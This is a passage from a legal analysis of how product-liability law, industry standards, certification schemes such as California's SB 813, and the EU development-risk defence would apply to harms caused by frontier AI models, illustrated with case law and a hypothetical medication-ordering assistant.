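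Some hospitals already dyed their disinfectant a deep colour, which would have revealed the leak. The England and Wales Court of Appeal refused to infer negligence from those hospitals' practice alone, because the anaesthetist had never heard of the precaution and did not know of the danger it addressed.

### When an industry's usual practice is not enough

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where the danger was familiar. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Forecasters in Arlington broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs had missed the reports because their captains' own radios were not working. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could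 say it had followed normal practice.

Judge Learned Hand did not accept industry custom as a defence. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Radio receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and everyone knew that storms were dangerous to a line of barges. A federal statute on ships' radios did not help the tug owner either, because it covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for hearing forecasts. A developer would have the same problem if it answered a claim about a deceptive model by showing that it had met a cybersecurity standard.

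Courts usually expect more of a product's makers than of its users. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos from 1936 to 1969 and died of the lung diseases it caused. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld a jury's verdict against six manufacturers. It held each of them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant keeping up with the science and testing its own products rather than waiting for others to discover the dangers.

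In 1947 a semi-official body of industrial hygienists recommended a limit of five million particles of asbestos dust per cubic foot of air, which it cut to two million in 1968. The manufacturers never told workers about the limit, checked whether their exposure exceeded it, or tried to find out whether it was reliable. They cited a 1945 survey of shipyard workers that found only three cases of asbestosis, but 95 per cent of those men had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years to appear. A study published in 1965 found signs of asbestosis in almost half of the 1,522 insulation workers examined.

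The Fifth Circuit's reasoning applies fairly directly to frontier developers, because they know their models better than anyone else and can run tests that outsiders cannot. A developer that uses a public benchmark without checking whether it predicts the model's behaviour in use repeats one of the asbestos makers' mistakes. A developer that checked and found no problem has a better defence. The court expected manufacturers to do research in proportion to the danger, but not to discover everything.

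Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view of industry practice in 2009 (case VI ZR 107/08). A driver swerved onto a rough verge, and his car's side airbags went off although nothing had hit him. He said they had injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. The court held that a carmaker must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible when it puts the car on the market, as long as they are reasonable given the danger and the cost. Matching other carmakers is not enough, because a whole industry can fall behind. If the maker cannot remove a danger, it must at least warn of it, and for a grave danger it may have to keep the product off the market. The court sent the claim back for a new hearing without finding the airbag defective.

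### Liability for a risk nobody could have known

For a short time, the Supreme Court of New Jersey went much further. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that the dangers of their products had been scientifically unknowable when they sold them. The court struck out that defence without deciding whether it was true. It reasoned that strict liability depended on whether the product was dangerous without a warning, and that the maker's ignorance did not reduce the danger.

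The court gave three practical reasons for its ruling. Manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, whereas a sick worker cannot. Companies also help determine what is knowable, because they decide how much to spend on safety research, and liability gives them a reason to spend more. Finally, a jury would struggle to determine what scientists could have discovered decades earlier if they had looked. The second reason is especially relevant to AI, since a few developers control the models, the computers and much of the research. An obvious weakness of the ruling is that a company cannot warn people about a danger that no amount of research would have revealed.

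Two years later the same court drew back. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a woman's teeth had turned grey because she had taken an antibiotic as a small child. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and asked instead whether the company knew or should have known of the danger when it sold the drug. It kept part of the earlier approach by making the company prove that the information had not been available. The company also had to warn people once it learned of the danger. Most American courts now hold makers responsible only for failing to warn of foreseeable risks. (European law has its own statutory defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.)

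The rule in *Feldman* on the burden of proof would matter a great deal in a case about a frontier model. The developer has the records, and an injured customer cannot see its internal tests, so she would find it very hard to show what the developer knew in a particular month.

### How much weight compliance carries when a product is said to be defective

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises US case law in its Restatements. Under section 4 of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce, but a product that complies may still be defective, though the court should take its compliance into account. Section 4 doesn't cover private standards, so following one gives a company no stronger protection than following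 a regulation.

According to the official commentary, a court may occasionally accept compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, addresses the exact problem in the case, and came out of a thorough process with real expertise. It also gives compliance little or no weight if someone misled the agency or withheld important information from it. A frontier standard that took 41 months to write would have trouble qualifying as recent. A developer that sat on the drafting committee and didn't disclose its own worrying test results might be found to have withheld important information.

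English judges have reached a similar position on artificial hips. In *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016), the steel shaft of a hip implant broke about three years after surgery. Mr Justice Hickinbottom said that compliance with the required standards was not a complete defence but could carry considerable weight, because a regulator had set them at a level it thought safe enough. He found that the implant was not defective. Every such implant will break under enough stress, so a single break does not show that the design was less safe than patients were entitled to expect.

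*Gee v DePuy International* (2018) concerned about 300 patients with metal-on-metal hips, which can shed metal debris into the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews held that the product had to meet the level of safety people were entitled to expect when it first went on sale. But she allowed evidence from any time up to the trial on whether it had met that level. The patients lost because they did not prove that these hips were materially more likely to fail early than comparable ones. Here too compliance was relevant, and its weight depended on the facts.

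Under this approach, a court can use a new test as evidence against an old model. Suppose a developer releases a coding agent in 2026, when users are entitled to expect that it will not delete their files without permission. In 2028 a better test shows that it has done so in one session in 500 since its release. The court would still apply the 2026 expectation, but it could use the 2028 test to decide whether the agent met it. The court could find the agent unsafe even though the old standard did not detect the fault.

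Meeting a harmonised standard may also fail to settle a contract claim. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016, a builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Irish law required goods to be of merchantable quality, and the parties disputed how a harmonised standard for the stone affected that requirement. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, a holding that *Public.Resource.Org* later built on. But the presumption that goods meeting the standard were fit for use existed to help them move freely between member states, so it did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the seller had breached the contract.

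The judgment concerned an older law on construction products, but the reasoning probably extends to the AI Act. If the Commission cites a standard for frontier models, a developer that follows it will be presumed to comply with the Act when dealing with the regulator, but perhaps not when its customers sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, resembles the American Restatement in giving more weight to a breach of safety rules than to compliance with them. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive contains no presumption that a product that meets those requirements is free of defects.

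### When official approval does block a claim

US federal law sometimes protects a company from lawsuits when following a standard would not. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after its most demanding review. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this bar also covered damages claims that amounted to such requirements. Patients could still sue if the maker had broken the federal rules.

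The FDA's review was far more thorough than a check against a general standard. According to the Court, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind, compared with about 20 hours for a device presented as substantially equivalent to an older one. In 1996 the Court had refused to give the same protection to devices presented as substantially equivalent.

A year after *Riegel*, the Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the other way. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not barred lawsuits like hers over prescription drugs. The company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission and remained responsible for the label as new evidence came in. A frontier developer is more like the drug company, because it can add a safeguard or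 change its instructions at any time after release.

The table shows how the results varied with the norm and with what people knew.

| Case | Kind of norm | Who knew what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roe* | Normal medical practice | Competent anaesthetists did not know of the danger | Not negligent |
| *Baker*, average employers | Official limit | Published figures showed some harm, which officials accepted | Protected until 1990 |
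| *Baker*, two larger employers | Same limit | Managers understood the danger by 1983 | Duty to act from 1985 |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Industry practice | Everyone knew about storms, and one line supplied radios | Liable |
| *Borel* | Recommended exposure limit | Research had shown the danger, and the makers never tested | Liable |
| *Beshada* | None | The court assumed that nobody could have known | No defence |
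| *Wilkes* | Mandatory device standards | A regulator had set the level of safety | Strong evidence for the maker, which won |
| *James Elliott* | Harmonised standard | The stone's defect appeared after building | Presumption not binding in contract |
| *Riegel* | Federal approval of one device | The agency had reviewed that device in depth | Claim barred |

Companies fared best in court when a public authority had closely examined the danger that later caused the harm. They fared worst when they knew more than the standard reflected, or could easily have learned more. A frontier developer that checks its own model against a general standard has had no such outside examination, and it usually knows more than the people who wrote the standard. A court is therefore likely to treat its compliance as useful evidence of care and then ask to see its internal test results.

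### California's attempt to create a defence for certified AI

Some legislators and policy researchers want to give developers more certainty than this. The best-known attempt is California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. The original bill would have had the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, and the law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield".

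Under a later, milder version of the bill, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if the model was certified when the harm occurred, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The injured person could have offered contrary evidence. She already has to prove a lack of care in an ordinary negligence claim, so the presumption might have changed less than the word "immunity" suggests. It would mainly have given juries an official reason to trust the developer.

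That version sensibly tied the presumption to whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. Suppose a body certified a model in January, researchers broke the test in March, and the body withdrew the certificate in April. The developer would have had the presumption for an injury in February but not for one in May. It would also have had the presumption for an injury in late March, even though researchers had already broken the test. To overcome it, the injured person would have needed to show that a careful developer would have reacted within days.

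Legislators dropped the defence from the bill. They rewrote the bill in January 2026, and the Senate passed it that month by 31 votes to 7, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). Under the amended bill, a new state commission would choose "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 813*. Later amendments gave the job to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The legislature approved the final text at the end of August, as MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported, and it became law on 9 September.

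The official summary of the law mentions no defence or presumption for developers. By 1 January 2028, the agency must take steps to select and regulate the verification organisations, and must set up working groups to help identify standards. A developer could still show a court a favourable report from one of these organisations, but the court would weigh it like other evidence of care.

Other American laws do offer a defence. Since 2018, Ohio has allowed companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. When the framework changes, they have a year to conform to the new version. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, protects companies that discover a violation through internal review and otherwise substantially comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Only the state's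 attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence does not affect claims by injured people.

### Whether certified developers should have a defence

Supporters mainly argue that because certification is voluntary, companies need a reason to pay for it and let outsiders examine their models. Protection from lawsuits is a strong reason and costs the state almost nothing. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a similar exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that submit to an approved private body would gain protection against claims over their users' misuse of the models. Certification would also let specialists judge technical questions before a model is released, instead of leaving them to a jury years later in a case about one injured person. Small companies would gain the most certainty, because a single large claim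 could ruin them.

Unless the state or an insurer compensated them, people injured by a certified model would bear losses that the developer could have spread among its customers. According to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, critics of the original SB 813 feared that the defence would make developers less accountable, especially if the certifying bodies became too close to the companies they certified. That worry is realistic when developers can choose their certifier and a certificate saves them millions of dollars in claims, because the least demanding body would attract the most business.

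*California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned legislators against deciding too early what rules should exist and who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort. Trout and colleagues had much the same concern about standards.

A broad defence would also weaken the incentive that the older cases gave companies to test their products beyond what any norm required. After *Borel*, manufacturers had good reason to do this because a court would hold them to an expert's knowledge. If a certificate protected a developer regardless of what it knew, further testing could reveal problems but could not improve the developer's legal position. Two larger employers in *Baker* faced a weaker form of this problem, because what they had learned about noise made them liable earlier.

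Legislators could write a narrower defence that avoids most of these problems. It would cover only the dangers the certifier had tested for, and it would end once the developer knew, or should have known, that the tests missed the problem. A developer that had withheld relevant results from the certifier would get no protection. Ohio's one-year period for catching up would be too long for frontier models, so the deadline would have to be weeks or months. The developer would also have to hand over its internal test records if sued, because otherwise the injured person could rarely prove what the developer knew.

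## The development-risk defence when knowledge changes after sale

European law already has a development-risk defence, which lets a producer escape liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that followed every standard and was then surprised by a new kind of failure would probably try to use it.

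### The compromise of 1985

Under Directive 85/374, the EU's first product liability law, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. Under the defence in Article 7(e), the producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market did not allow anyone to discover "the existence of the defect".

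The Commission originally opposed the defence, and its 1976 draft made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. *Objections to the Development Risk Defence* (Stolker, 1990) attributes the change to three committees, two of them in the European Parliament. Supporters of the defence thought it unfair to hold a company liable for something undiscoverable, and feared that companies would stop launching new products. The Commission warned in 1979 that the defence would leave consumers to bear the risk of the unknown. The problem was largely hypothetical, as none of the national delegations in the working group could give an example of such damage from its own experience.

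The governments agreed only after making the defence optional. Arbour (2014) explains in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence* that Finland and Luxembourg left it out altogether, while other states excluded particular products from it, such as medicines in Germany, food in Spain and blood products in France.

France also tried to deny the defence to producers that failed to act once a danger became apparent after sale. In 2002 the Court of Justice held in case C-52/00 that a state could accept or reject the defence but could not add its own condition, so only knowledge at the time of sale counted under the 1985 directive. A company that learned of a defect the day after the sale could keep the defence, although it might still be liable for negligence under national law.

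### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. Under the British law implementing the directive, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this test reintroduced negligence, because a company could win by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

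The Commission lost because it could not point to any British judgment that had applied the law wrongly. But the European Court of Justice interpreted Article 7(e) strictly. It held that the measure is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge in any field, rather than the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry. A court presumes that the producer had this knowledge, whatever its staff had read. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on the market.

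Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, had explained what "accessible" might mean. *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), an English High Court judgment on infected blood, quotes his opinion. He thought a single scientist's isolated warning was enough to make a risk foreseeable. But he contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that never left the region. He wrote that it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian study.

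Following a standard is therefore not enough to establish the defence. Suppose a standard published in 2026 requires five robustness tests, and a 2025 paper describes a kind of disturbance that makes models fail but that none of the tests cover. A developer whose model passes all five tests has followed the standard, but the defence fails because anyone could have read the paper. The standard is still some evidence of what experts knew, since a thorough and recent one would probably cover a well-known danger, but one accessible paper outweighs that evidence.

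EU law has a separate defence for defects caused by complying with legal requirements, but it would rarely help here, because harmonised standards are voluntary and a standard that omits a test doesn't require anyone to build an unsafe model.

Few publications are now as hard to find as Tesauro's Manchurian journal. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* argues that companies can no longer realistically claim that research was inaccessible, because they can find and translate a Chinese paper in seconds. The law firm sees a new difficulty, which is the amount and quality of the research they find. A search for papers on measles and encephalitis would have produced a few hundred results in 2000 and tens of thousands by the time the firm wrote. Many papers are also unreliable. In a 2016 survey, 70 per cent of researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's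 experiment. Hogan Lovells suggests that AI could help companies search the literature. A frontier developer that sells such a tool would have particular trouble arguing that it could not find a paper about its own model.

### When the risk is known but nobody can find the faulty item

National courts have had to decide whether the defence covers a known danger that nobody can detect in a particular item. In the English case, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and estimated the share in the UK at 1 to 3 per cent. According to BIICL's case summary, *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*, no screening test existed until 1989. The authority argued that it could not have discovered the infection in any particular bag, and that it had a duty to supply blood.

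Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence, holding that it protects producers only against unknown risks. Once accessible research has revealed a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are dangerous. It can insure itself against the claims. BIICL calls this the seminal case on the directive, but it is the decision of one trial judge and does not bind courts in other countries.

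Burton relied partly on a German judgment of 1995, in which a refillable mineral-water bottle with a chip or hairline crack exploded and injured someone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the defence did not apply, because people had long known that refillable bottles of fizzy drinks could be dangerous. It made no difference that some cracks would escape every reasonable check. Arbour notes that the court also limited the defence to design faults. Burton disagreed with that limit and thought a manufacturing fault could qualify the first time it occurred, before anyone knew of the problem.

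The County Court of Amsterdam accepted the defence in 1999. A patient had contracted HIV from screened blood because the donor's infection was too recent for the test to detect. The blood foundation estimated the risk at one in a million. The court found the blood defective, since the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV, but ruled for the foundation because a newer test was not yet practical for routine screening. Burton could not tell whether anyone had argued before the Dutch court that known risks fall outside the defence.

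On the English and German view, frontier developers could seldom rely on the defence. They know that their models sometimes invent facts or take destructive actions, and some publish how often this happens in tests. If such a model deletes a user's photographs, the developer can't escape liability because nobody could have predicted which session would go wrong, just as the Blood Authority couldn't escape liability because it couldn't predict which bag would be infected.

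A new kind of failure is harder to judge, because the result depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. Suppose a model confuses medicine doses only when the user switches languages mid-conversation. The injured user will describe the defect as wrong medical information, a problem known for years, while the developer will describe it as an unknown fault in handling two languages. If courts accept the broad description, almost nothing is left of the defence, since nearly every failure is an example of some known problem, but if they accept the narrow one, a developer can present each failure as new. A sensible middle course would be to ask whether a competent developer would have known from existing research what to look for.

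### Whether the defence should exist at all

Courts have had few opportunities to settle such questions. Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues found that companies had rarely used the defence in court. Their study, *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, was carried out for the European Commission by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute. One reason they give is that many disputes end in confidential settlements. Another is that injured people can often rely on national rules that are more generous to them. Producers told the researchers that the small number of cases showed that the law had found the right balance.

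Stolker thought the states should leave the defence out of their national laws, partly because it rewards ignorance. A company can do as little research as possible, launch quickly and later claim that nobody knew of the defect. A court could answer that more research would have revealed the defect, but it would then have to decide whether the company should have done one more year of research or five. Stolker also doubted that experts can reliably reconstruct what science could have discovered five or ten years earlier. The producer has the burden of proof, but an injured person may still have to pay experts to argue with a large company.

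Stolker also objects to the accessibility test. If a researcher in Finland has found the defect, he argues, then it was possible to find it, whether or not a Dutch manufacturer could have read the Finnish paper. He would make an exception only for discoveries made by pure chance. The Court of Justice rejected this position seven years later when it required the knowledge to be accessible. But his reasoning is useful when researchers find a fault using methods that were available to everyone, because the manufacturer could have found it too.

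Supporters of the defence reply that companies would innovate less without it. Alaimo and colleagues predicted that abolishing it would encourage small improvements but reduce basic research, radical innovation and the variety of products. Their surveys and case studies supported this prediction, but companies have an interest in saying that liability reduces innovation. Comparing countries did little to test the prediction, because the two states without the defence, Finland and Luxembourg, were too small for reliable statistics, and most large companies sold in countries with and without it.

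The evidence on insurance is mixed. Stolker reports that European insurers generally expected to cover these risks, assuming a limit on liability. For medicines, they estimated a premium of 0.05% to 0.6% of sales, which would add between 1 and 15 cents to the price of a $25 medicine. When Germany made drug companies liable for such damage, premiums rose sharply and then fell substantially. Alaimo and colleagues found no difference in insurance rates between states that had implemented the directive differently, but expected that the riskiest high-technology industries would find no insurer.

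Frontier AI looks more like those industries than like an ordinary medicine, since one faulty model could harm millions of users at once. That risk is a stronger argument for capping a developer's total liability, or for the compensation fund that Alaimo and colleagues suggest, than for leaving the whole loss with the people injured.

### What changes under the 2024 directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left out products first sold on that day, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this. Models already on sale stay under the old law, but a substantial modification counts as a new release. According to the recitals in the September 2024 version, the European Union's *Directive of the European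 Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification.

Article 4(1) makes software a product, which settles a long-standing doubt. The recitals expressly include AI systems and software that people use through the cloud. If another company builds a frontier model into its own app, the model is a component, and Article 8 can make both companies liable. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

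Under Article 6 of the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a firm's business records, the firm has no claim under the directive and must rely on its contract or other national law. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim either.

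Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but extends the relevant period. A producer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates or upgrades. A developer that runs a model on its own servers normally has control for as long as it offers the model.

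The word "or" lets a developer argue that it needs to prove only one of the two alternatives, and so escapes liability if nobody could have found the defect on launch day, regardless of what researchers discovered later. Recital 52 supports the opposite reading, because it refers only to knowledge during the period of control. The longer period would also have little purpose if a producer could choose the earlier date. Courts will therefore probably require the defect to have been undiscoverable until the harm occurred, which would give the EU part of the rule that France once tried to adopt alone. No court has yet decided the point.

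Another change affects a separate defence, which lawyers may confuse with the development-risk defence. Article 11(1)(c) lets a producer escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. If a model is safe when it goes on the market in January and an update makes it dangerous in April, the developer can't rely on its having been safe in January. The developer can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the new defect.

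The injured person also gets help proving her claim. Once she has shown that it is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, with protection for trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions, but it must prove the development-risk defence.

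Article 18 still allows states to exclude the defence. A state that already excludes it may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The state must normally wait six months after notifying the Commission before adopting it. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for frontier models alone.

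Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (Article 22). An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so if her government misses the deadline, she will have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as they can.

### A model released in January 2027

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 a company releases a household assistant built on its own new frontier model. The company follows the Code of Practice and every applicable standard. The assistant can order groceries and medicines. To save memory, it condenses long conversations into notes. On 10 March, university researchers publish a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, showing that these notes sometimes reverse a warning, so that "never order ibuprofen" becomes "order ibuprofen".

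On 20 June the assistant orders ibuprofen for a woman who takes a blood thinner and had told it never to order the drug. She takes the tablets, assuming the assistant has checked them, and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. She sues in a country that has implemented the directive and kept the defence.

The directive applies because the assistant is software released after 8 December 2026 and the woman suffered a physical injury. She must show that the assistant was defective. Under Article 7, the court asks what safety the public is entitled to expect, and people can reasonably expect an assistant not to turn a medical warning into its opposite. The court takes safety requirements into account, so the company's conformity counts in its favour, but neither conformity nor a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes would outweigh such a basic failure. If the company fixes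 the fault in July, the better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

The company then turns to the development-risk defence, which it must first apply to the state of knowledge in January. The first difficulty is that Article 11(1)(e) covers what people could have discovered as well as what they had. If the researchers found the fault by holding long conversations with the assistant and reading its notes, they used methods that were available to everyone in January, and the company could have done the same before the launch. The defence would then probably fail regardless of the preprint's date.

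Suppose instead that the researchers could find the defect only with a technique they invented in February for tracing how the model condenses text. The company can then plausibly prove that nobody could have found the defect in January. Under the 1985 directive, it would probably win on that basis. Under the new directive, the court must also consider the months up to June, because the company ran the assistant on its own servers and could have changed it at any time. The preprint was in English and free to read, and Tesauro thought that even one isolated opinion was enough. If the court reads the "or" in line with recital 52, the defence fails.

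This result is the same even if the company complied with every clause of the standards and the Code, and even if the standards bodies did not hear of the problem until July. The doubtful reputation of preprints doesn't help the company much either, since the company could have tested the claim on its own assistant.

The result would be less certain if the woman had been injured on 11 March, the day after publication. The directive gives producers no fixed period in which to react, whereas the British judges in *Baker* allowed employers two years. But Tesauro wanted courts to consider the actual opportunities for information to circulate, so a court could reasonably hold that research posted a day earlier was not yet accessible. That reasoning might protect a company for a few days, but hardly for three months.

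A developer that lets people download its model has a better argument. It can publish a corrected version, so it may still have control under Article 4(5), but it can't make users install that version. Under the recitals, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing safety update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. If the company released a corrected model in April and the woman kept using the old one, a court might apply the same idea or reduce her compensation because she was careless. The company can't make this argument if it never released a correction.

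### When only one company knew

Suppose instead that nobody published a preprint, but the company's own staff discovered the fault in February with a new internal technique, recorded it in a private report and did nothing. The company might argue that its research was not accessible. Burton gave this argument some support in the blood case when he suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal was unpublished research kept inside a particular company's laboratory. Recital 52 also bases the test on accessible knowledge rather than on what the producer actually knew.

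That argument should fail. The Court of Justice disregarded producers' actual knowledge so that they could not benefit from knowing less than the best scientists. Using the same rule to protect a company that knew more would be perverse. The company's own research was also plainly accessible to it. The issue didn't arise in Burton's case, so his remark did not affect his decision, and he may have been thinking of a manufacturer without access to another firm's laboratory. The woman could seek the report under Article 9 and also sue for negligence, where a company's own knowledge counts against it. Still, courts have not settled the point, and Arbour treats the knowledge that producers generate about their own products as one of the difficult questions judges need to clarify.

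The company has a much better case if only a rival knew about the fault. Suppose a competitor discovered the same fault in its own model in February, fixed it and told nobody. The company could not have read that research, so the rival's result would not defeat the defence. The rival's method matters more. If the rival used a secret technique, the defence probably holds. If it simply ran long conversations and read the notes, its success is strong evidence that the company could have found the fault too. Stolker's argument about the Finnish researcher is convincing here even under the accessibility test, because the company had access to the method, though not to the result.

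The table shows how the likely results differ under the two directives, assuming that the old one covers the assistant at all.

| What had revealed the fault by June 2027 | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no existing method could have | Defence holds | Defence holds |
| March preprint, using a method invented in February | Probably holds | Probably fails |
| March preprint, using methods public in January | Probably fails | Probably fails |
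| The company's own private research in February, using a new method | Probably holds | Probably fails |
| A rival's private research in February, using a secret method | Probably holds | Probably holds |
| A rival's private research in February, using methods public in January | Probably fails | Probably fails |

The woman may never learn about a rival's research. Article 9 lets her seek evidence from the company she is suing, but the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The company must prove that nobody could have discovered the fault, but it doesn't know what its competitors have found either. Both sides would depend mainly on published work and on experts who could explain what a competent developer would have tested in January.

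## What happens to a certificate when the science changes

Courts usually wait until somebody has been hurt to ask what a company could have known. Officials can act earlier by stripping a standard of its legal effect, withdrawing a certificate, or ordering a company to change its product. Some of these corrections can take days, but others have taken more than a decade.

### Withdrawing a citation

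Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard and ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw its citation. The Commission consults national experts before it decides. Article 11 sets no deadline for the decision, and companies keep the presumption of conformity in the meantime.

In December 2014 the Netherlands objected to the standard for whirlpool baths. It argued that the standard took too little account of the rules for electrical installations, so the first fault in a compliant bath could kill someone. The standards bodies agreed a new draft with the Dutch in 2021 but never offered it to the Commission for citation. In July 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1457* withdrew the old standard's citation, but only from 18 January 2027, to give manufacturers time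 to adapt. Companies can therefore rely on a standard that the Commission has judged inadequate until more than 12 years after the Dutch objection.

Other objections have moved faster. In January 2024 Germany objected to the toy standard because it did not properly cover wave rollers, low ride-on toys whose wheels can crush a child's fingers. The drafting committee replied that the toy in one accident seemed to violate the existing standard, and that the committee was already writing stricter rules. Germany answered that the stricter rules proved the existing standard was inadequate. The Commission agreed with Germany and restricted the standard's citation 20 months after the objection, removing the presumption of conformity only for the clauses on wave rollers (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785*, 2025). The same method would suit an AI standard, because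 the Commission could remove the presumption for one outdated test and keep it for the rules on record-keeping.

A standard can also lose its effect almost by accident. In December 2014, Germany objected that the test in a blender standard used a probe that didn't match human fingers. A new law replaced the old one in 2016, and the European Commission's new list of standards left the blender standard out. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1464* (2025) explains that the presumption of conformity had therefore ended years before the Commission ruled on the objection in July 2025.

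The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports that people consider the procedure "too long, cumbersome and inefficient", and that most cited standards are more than five years old. Governments also rarely use the procedure. The Commission's *Notification system* lists 43 objections between June 2013 and December 2025, fewer than four a year. This may be because most standards are sound, or because governments don't think an objection is worth the effort.

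The AI Act adds a second way to start the procedure. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a national authority that restricts a non-compliant AI system must report whether a flawed standard contributed to the problem. If another country objects to the restriction, or the Commission doubts that it is lawful, the Commission has six months from the authority's notification to decide whether it was justified. If the restriction was justified and the standard was at fault, the Commission must review the standard under Article 11.

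That route applies only to AI systems, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. If the Commission ever cites a standard for frontier models and researchers then break its main test, a government or the Parliament would have to object.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would under a harmonised standard. The Commission can write them only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that doesn't meet the request or neglects fundamental rights. It must also consult an advisory forum and put the draft to a committee of member states.

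The Commission's power to adopt common specifications helps much more when a standard is missing than when one is out of date. The Commission may use it only if it has cited no standard for the same requirements and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. To replace an obsolete robustness test, it would first have to withdraw the old citation under Article 11. It can't use the power for frontier models yet, because it hasn't requested a standard for them.

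### Certificates that expire and systems that change

Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for the uses listed in the Act and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it after a new assessment. If the body finds before the certificate expires that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem in time.

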